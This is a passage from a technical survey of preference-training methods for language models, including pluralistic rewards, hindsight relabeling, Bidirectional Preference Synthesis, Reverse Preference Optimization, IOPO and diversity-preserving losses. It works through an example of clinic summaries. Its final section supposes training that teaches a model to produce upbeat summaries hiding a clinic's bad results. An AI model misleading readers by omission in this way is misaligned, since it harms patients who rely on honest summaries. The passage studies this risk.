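Suppose readers who want waiting times first give A a reward of 1 and D a reward of 0, and budget readers do the reverse. If we ignore the penalty, the best policy writes each summary half the time, whether budget readers make up 40 per cent of the population or 1 per cent. So this method can lead the policy to write a response that almost everyone rejected. If another summary gave both the wait and the costs in its first bullet and earned a reward of 0.7 from each group, the policy would write only that summary and drop both groups' favourites.

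The result depends on comparing rewards between groups, which preference pairs do not support. Adding 10 to all of the budget readers' rewards would not change any predicted choice, but the other group would then always be worst off, and D would disappear.

In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the majority wanted positive film reviews and did not care about length, while the minority wanted short ones and did not care about sentiment. Ordinary training produced positive reviews but did not meet the minority's preference for short ones. The researchers report that their method served both groups better. This conflict is easier to resolve than the one between A and D because a short, positive review satisfies both groups.

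*MPO* (2025) points out that competing objectives can make the method's training unstable, and that using several reward models with reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

Grouping people by background instead may not explain much of their disagreement. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the analysis allowed traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27 per cent. Traits could not have explained a large share, since most of the variation was between prompts, and Li and colleagues regard their effect as small but systematic. However, adapting models to individual raters improved predictions of their judgements.

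### Carelessness, harm and the need to answer

All of these methods would preserve mistakes as well as values. Suppose everyone prefers A to D, but one judge in five clicks the wrong button. The labels would look the same as those from a population in which one person in five sincerely prefers D. With three judges, a split of two to one would occur 48 per cent of the time in both cases. Using bigger anonymous panels would give a more precise estimate of the 20 per cent, but we still couldn't tell whether those labels were mistakes or sincere preferences.

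Asking judges the same question again would expose many of their slips, and their reasons are also informative. The annotators in Muhumuza and colleagues' data had highlighted the words that led them to their labels. When two annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, their highlights overlapped substantially in 73 per cent of cases, and some pairs had marked exactly the same words. They had evidently read the same passage but disagreed about what counts as hateful. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that, with three annotators per post, they cannot tell whether a particular split reflects culture, personal interpretation or error.

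Carelessness does not seem to explain most disagreement in preference data. Xu and colleagues, in their paper on label variation, say that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues studied. They want developers to preserve disagreement for its own sake, and not only to improve performance, because it reflects the variety of human values. That is a moral position, and a higher benchmark score couldn't prove or disprove it. More practically, they ask developers to publish each annotator's labels, which would be useful even to someone who thinks most disagreement is noise.

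Some sincere preferences are not worth serving. Some people want a chatbot to insult a minority, and a method that protects the worst-off group could give them considerable influence. Halpern and colleagues partly address this by removing reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, and prove that this need not ruin calibration. But their test does not measure how harmful a reward function is, so one that agreed with most people about recipes and spreadsheets would pass even if it favoured abuse in the few pairs where abuse was an option. Majorities can have harmful preferences too. Chua and colleagues include only responses that are acceptable under a "legitimate" frame, so somebody still has to decide which frames are legitimate. Developers can make that decision openly, as a separate rule about what the model may say, and then preserve disagreement within those limits.

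A deployed system also has to give an answer even when its judges disagree. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which issues one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions. When the disagreement is about the date of Malaysia's independence, a single sentence can give both dates and explain the difference. But Summaries A and D already contain the same facts, so the system has to choose which fact to put first. It can serve both kinds of reader only if it knows who is asking or the reader says what they want.

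## Rejected responses that are right for another request

Summary C loses to summary A in a preference pair, but it would win if the user asked for a paragraph. The pair doesn't include that information, and several training methods add it by pairing the rejected response with a request that it satisfies.

### Changing the request to fit the response

The idea comes from robotics, where an untrained robot fails at almost everything and so gets almost no reward to learn from. Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 method, changes the goal after the attempt. If a robot arm is supposed to push a block to one spot but pushes it to another, the method records the attempt as a success at pushing the block to the second spot.

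Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, treat an instruction as the goal. Their method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), samples answers to reasoning questions, checks them, and rewrites each instruction to match the result. A wrong answer is paired with "Generate a wrong answer", an instruction it follows correctly. HIR then fine-tunes the model on these pairs, with an extra loss that makes each answer more likely under its own instruction than under the others, to keep the model from ignoring the instruction. On 12 reasoning tasks, HIR beat PPO by 11.2 per cent and a method that imitates only the correct answers by 32.6 per cent.

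HIR could use summary B, which has the wrong waiting time, in the same way. But hardly anyone would ask for a wrong answer, so the new instruction labels the defect without giving B a use. More recent methods look for a goal that the attempt really achieved:

- *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) changes the target in an arithmetic problem to the result that the model reached.
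- In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a vision-language model watches a video of a robot's failed attempt and describes what the robot did. A separate query then checks whether the attempt completes the new instruction, and may answer "unsure".
- *AgentHER* (2026) rewrites the goals of failed runs by software agents. It keeps a new goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two judging models are both confident that the run achieved it.

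The label on a behaviour can affect what a system learns as much as the behaviour itself does. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes a system that writes itself lessons from agents' past runs. It writes a lesson about what went wrong in a failed run, but when the same behaviour is relabelled as a success at another task, it writes a lesson about what to do. Relabelling improved success rates on every benchmark in the paper.

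Changing the request can also lose information. Once C is relabeled as a good answer to a request for a paragraph, the data no longer shows that it was a bad answer to a request for bullets.

### Marking text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept bad text in the training data but labelled it. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, based on an automatic scorer's rating. The model learned to predict the marked text in the usual way. To generate text, they gave the model the "good" marker first. In the tests on toxicity and personal data, they also set the probability of both markers to zero during generation, according to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). This kept the model from switching to "bad" partway through.

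The markers lowered the average toxicity score of a 124-million-parameter model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. On toxicity, they balanced safety and general ability better than the alternatives, which included deleting toxic documents and directly lowering the probability of toxic sentences.

Two markers are enough for insults, which few users want. But they are too coarse for the clinic summaries, because B, C and D could all get the "bad" marker after losing to A. A user who wanted a paragraph would then have to ask for bad text, and might instead get a summary with a wrong waiting time.

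### Keeping both verdicts

An instruction can specify much more than a marker. Wang and colleagues propose Bidirectional Preference Synthesis (BPS), which keeps a response as rejected under its original prompt and makes it the chosen response under a new prompt. Suppose the original prompt asks for two bullets covering the wait and the costs, and the model writes C.

1. **Find a partial failure.** The trainers sample three responses per prompt and count how many of its checkable requirements each one meets. C meets two out of three. BPS concentrates on near misses, which meet at least half.
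2. **Correct it.** A stronger model, the teacher, explains what is wrong. The model in training then rewrites its own response, and the new version has to meet every requirement. Here the result is A.
3. **Keep the original pair.** Under the two-bullet prompt, A is the chosen response and C the rejected one.
4. **Screen the failure.** The teacher summarises what C achieves and decides whether it could be a good answer to another request.
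5. **Write that request.** The teacher might write "Summarise the clinic's annual report in one short paragraph, covering waiting times and costs". The prompt may not quote C or ask for a copy of it.
6. **Check the result.** A separate call to the teacher confirms that the prompt makes sense alone, that C satisfies it completely and that A is clearly worse. If both responses would do, BPS drops the reversed pair.
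7. **Add the reversed pair.** Under the paragraph prompt, C is the chosen response and A the rejected one. Ordinary DPO then trains on both pairs.

DPO can reduce its loss on the original pair by making C less likely under every prompt, but this increases its loss on the reversed pair. Suppose training lowers C's log-ratio by 10 under both prompts and leaves A's unchanged. With a beta of 0.1, the loss on the original pair falls from 0.69 to 0.31, but the loss on the reversed pair rises from 0.69 to 1.31. The total rises from 1.39 to 1.63, so the model has to learn when a paragraph is appropriate.

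### What the filter removes

The screening in step 4 excludes responses that contain factual, mathematical or logical errors, invented facts or unsafe content, and responses that are incoherent or incomplete. A version of C that gave the wait as 21 days would therefore be used only as a rejected response.

Wang and colleagues started with 6,000 responses to 2,000 prompts, and 2,428 of the responses were near misses by the count in step 1. Only 316 of these became candidates for a reversed pair, and 282 of those (89 per cent) passed the final check. A reversed pair needs a correction, and the researchers accepted corrections for only 1,443 of the 2,428 near misses, so the responses that dropped out were not all degraded copies.

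The filter seems to let few degraded copies through. In an audit of 200 held-out pairs, three people judged each pair without knowing which response had originally failed. For 99 per cent of the pairs, the majority preferred the failed response under the new prompt. The audit covered only pairs that had passed the filter, so it can't show how many useful near misses the filter discarded.

Most of the accepted responses resemble C. Among 433 validated pairs, 54 per cent involved format or structure, and 20 per cent involved wording, such as a missing keyword. Only 4 per cent involved an answer to a different question. In one of those, the prompt asked which country has the world's largest clock, and the model answered in Ukrainian that Russia is the largest country.

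### Results and controls

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with DPO on the 1,443 original pairs, and again with the 282 reversed pairs added (BPS). They then tested whether each model's implied rewards ranked the two responses correctly in 146 held-out pairs. Under the original prompts, ordinary DPO ranked 99.3 per cent of the pairs correctly and BPS 100 per cent. Under the new prompts, the figures were 6.8 per cent for ordinary DPO and 62.3 per cent for BPS.

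The untrained model has no score on this test, because its implied rewards are all zero. The 6.8 per cent therefore means that DPO had usually moved the model away from the failed response even where that response was right. DPO did worst on format failures, ranking only 2.2 per cent of 91 held-out examples correctly under the new prompts, compared with 71.4 per cent for BPS. This is good evidence that a rejection under one prompt carries over to others.

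BPS mostly cancelled that shift but did not create a strong preference the other way. The average margin per token under the new prompts rose from −0.349 to 0.011. The ranking test also does not show what the model would write, because a model that readily wrote paragraphs before training might still do so after a small shift.

Benchmarks of instruction-following test this more directly. Multi-IF, run here in eight languages, checks whether a model keeps following instructions over three turns of a conversation. The table includes two controls, each with the same number of reversed pairs as BPS. One shuffles the new prompts among the pairs, and the other mechanically alters the instructions that the response broke. All scores are percentages.

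| Training | IFBench | IFEval | Multi-IF, turn 1 | Multi-IF, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.63 | 87.18 | 85.72 | 69.45 |
| DPO on original pairs | 34.39 | 87.36 | 87.21 | 66.14 |
| With shuffled prompts | 33.16 | 88.28 | 87.57 | 68.32 |
| With mechanical reversals | 32.61 | 88.62 | 86.89 | 69.26 |
| BPS | 35.46 | 90.27 | 87.93 | 70.48 |

By the third turn, ordinary DPO was 3.31 points below the untrained model, while BPS was 1.03 points above it. The shuffled-prompt control recovered half of the gap between DPO and BPS, and the mechanical-reversal control recovered 72 per cent. Much of the benefit in long conversations may therefore come from sometimes raising the probability of rejected responses, even under a prompt they don't suit. The right prompt made more difference on IFBench, where both controls scored below the untrained model. It also mattered in the ranking test, where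 mechanical reversals raised accuracy under the new prompts to 32.9 per cent, about half of BPS's figure. Repeating 282 of the original pairs left accuracy at 6.8 per cent.

These are modest gains on one small model, and most of them come from a single training run. Over three runs, BPS's lead over DPO on IFEval averaged 1.0 point, compared with 2.9 in the table. DPO may also have been trained for too long. After 60 steps instead of 100, it scored 36.22 on IFBench, better than BPS, although its third-turn score was still only 66.74. By step 100, its IFBench responses averaged 5,920 tokens, compared with 1,584 for the untrained model and 2,565 for BPS. Adding more reversed pairs does not always help. With 30 for every 100 original pairs, the IFBench score fell to 32.82.

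Another concern is that the teacher, Gemini, wrote the new prompts for both training and the ranking test. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts written by a different model, Kimi-K2.6, and got nearly the same result (9.3 per cent for DPO and 61.6 per cent for BPS). The audit found 99 per cent of Gemini's prompts natural but only 83 per cent of Kimi's. The rest were usually judged unnatural because they made odd demands, such as exact paragraph counts or forbidden words. The original prompts make similar demands, so the gains might be smaller for people who ask casually.

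The carry-over also depends on the task. In a separate experiment on tool calls, where a wrong argument would have been right for another request, ordinary DPO already ranked 75.9 per cent of pairs correctly under the new prompts. BPS raised this to 82.4 per cent. A request for a tool call usually names the value it needs, which may help the model tell the two requests apart.

### Reversing instructions

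The mechanical control is modelled on Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO), which Huang, Lin and colleagues designed for prompts with many instructions (*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, 2025). A response that follows five of six instructions is normally preferred to one that follows three. But if the rejected response follows the one instruction that the preferred response breaks, training on the pair also teaches the model to break that instruction.

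RPO rewrites the prompt by reversing every instruction that the chosen response broke. For example, "must not exceed 200 words" becomes "must exceed 200 words". The chosen response then follows every instruction in its prompt. Either response in a pair can be the chosen one, under its own version of the prompt, and the loss requires a larger margin when the two differ on more instructions.

On SysBench, which tests whether a model obeys standing instructions over five turns, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 67.1 with RPO and 62.5 with DPO. With 70 billion parameters, the scores were 77.8 and 70.6. RPO still scored higher when both methods had the same number of pairs. These results are stronger than those of the mechanical control, which used only 282 reversed prompts and a different source of data.

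Reversing an instruction is easy, but the result may be a request that nobody would make. Huang and colleagues checked 500 reversals by hand and found 8.4 per cent unacceptable, while another 2.4 per cent of the instructions had no opposite. One bad reversal turned an instruction to encourage users who mention a challenge into one to discourage them. One of their ordinary examples requires the topic to be "vague so that users do not understand the rating criteria". For C, a reversal might produce "do not use two bullets", which a poem would also satisfy, whereas BPS would produce a request for the paragraph.

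### Putting two requests in one loss

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, build the comparison between requests into the loss. Their method takes two prompts that differ in some instructions, with a correct response to each. If s(x, y) is the log-ratio of policy to reference model for response y to prompt x, the loss for A and C is

```
loss = -log σ( beta * [ s(bullets, A)  +  s(paragraph, C)
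                      - s(bullets, C)  -  s(paragraph, A) ] )
```

C appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so making it less likely by the same factor under both prompts leaves the loss unchanged. Only a change that depends on the prompt can reduce the loss.

On IFEval's strict measure, a Llama model scored 74.3 before preference training, 71.5 after DPO and 78.2 after IOPO. On the paper's own test of prompts with several instructions, IOPO beat DPO by only 1.5 points. IOPO still did better overall when the researchers gave DPO both prompts as two separate pairs, which is how BPS arranges its data, so the joint loss seems to help beyond what the crossed data provides. IOPO needs about twice as much memory as DPO and took 34 hours to train instead of 26. It also needs a correct response to each prompt, which Huang and colleagues consider hard to obtain when the instructions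 are complex.

Crossed pairs are also useful for testing reward models. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) provides more than 20,000 examples, written by GPT-4 Turbo, in which changing the context reverses the preference between two responses. A reward model that ignored the context would be right only half the time.

### Several good responses to one request

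Summary D, which leads with costs, meets every requirement of the original prompt, so BPS would not select it for correction. To keep D available, the model has to give some probability to more than one good response to the same prompt.

In DPO, beta controls two things at once: how closely the policy follows the reference model, and how far it concentrates on the winning response. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, separate them. Their soft preference learning uses alpha for variety and beta for the influence of the reference model:

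```
loss = -log σ(  alpha * log( π(chosen|x) / π(rejected|x) )
              - beta  * log( π_ref(chosen|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) )  )
```

When alpha equals beta, this method is DPO, which made A 58 times as likely as D in the earlier example of a 60 to 40 split. With beta still at 0.1, raising alpha to 0.2 reduces that ratio to 7.6, and raising it to 1 reduces the ratio to 1.5, which matches the judges' split. A unanimous verdict still drives the loser's probability to zero, so the method, like DPO, can separate D from B only if the data contains many verdicts on each pair.

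Slocum and colleagues compared their method, soft preference learning, with raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to get more varied text. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities one token at a time and soon produces nonsense. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off on all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures, though quality still fell as variety increased. On mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium questions. Variety helped on hard ones, where the model could try different approaches. With 128 attempts at the hardest GSM8K problems, soft preference learning beat DPO by 10 per cent.

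The best results came from values of alpha between DPO's setting and full proportionality. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this is partly because favouring the majority corrects some of the judges' mistakes.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but change how they select pairs. They sample many responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model. The chosen response is the most unusual of the high-scoring ones, and the rejected response is the most typical of the low-scoring ones. In a task that asked for five words for a story, the trained model's output was 74.6 per cent more diverse than DPO's but scored 6.4 per cent lower on quality. The diversity measure counted distinct words, so it doesn't show whether readers wanted the extra variety.

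In another of their tasks, the rejected responses were mostly acceptable. The model had to invent a person with a name, a birthplace and a job, and the untrained model chose the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. Any properly formatted answer earned full marks, so the researchers used common answers as the rejected responses and rare answers as the chosen ones. With training on fresh samples, 52 per cent of the first names were distinct, compared with 12 per cent for DPO, and almost every answer was still valid. Here a rejection means only that the model gives an answer too often, and the model should still use the name Astrid occasionally.

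### When a suitable request is not enough

Summary E's cheerful wording hides the clinic's bad results. It would be a good answer to "Write two upbeat bullets for our publicity leaflet", and clinics do send requests like that. A method that only looks for a request the response satisfies would accept Summary E.

BPS might accept it too. Its filter excludes false and unsafe content, but every number in E is true, so whether E passes would depend on whether the teacher counts a misleading omission as untruthful. If E passed, the reversed pair would train the model to conceal bad results whenever a clinic wanted publicity. Trainers who object to this need an explicit rule against misleading omissions that applies to both the new prompt and the original.

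The methods that preserve variety could spread E further, because they can produce it without a request for publicity. Suppose 5 per cent of judges, perhaps the clinic's managers, prefer E to A. With an alpha of 1 and a neutral reference model, soft preference learning would make E about one nineteenth as likely as A for everyone who asks for a summary, including patients. Diverse Preference Optimization could even use E as the chosen response if its reward model scored E highly for its fluent writing, since E would differ from the plainer summaries.

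The "good" and "bad" markers suit E better, because the model can learn from the text without imitating it by default. But E is misleading because of what it leaves out, so the scorer that assigns the markers would need the clinic's report as well as E to detect the problem. Korbak and colleagues used scorers for toxic language, personal data and code style, all of which can be detected in the text itself.
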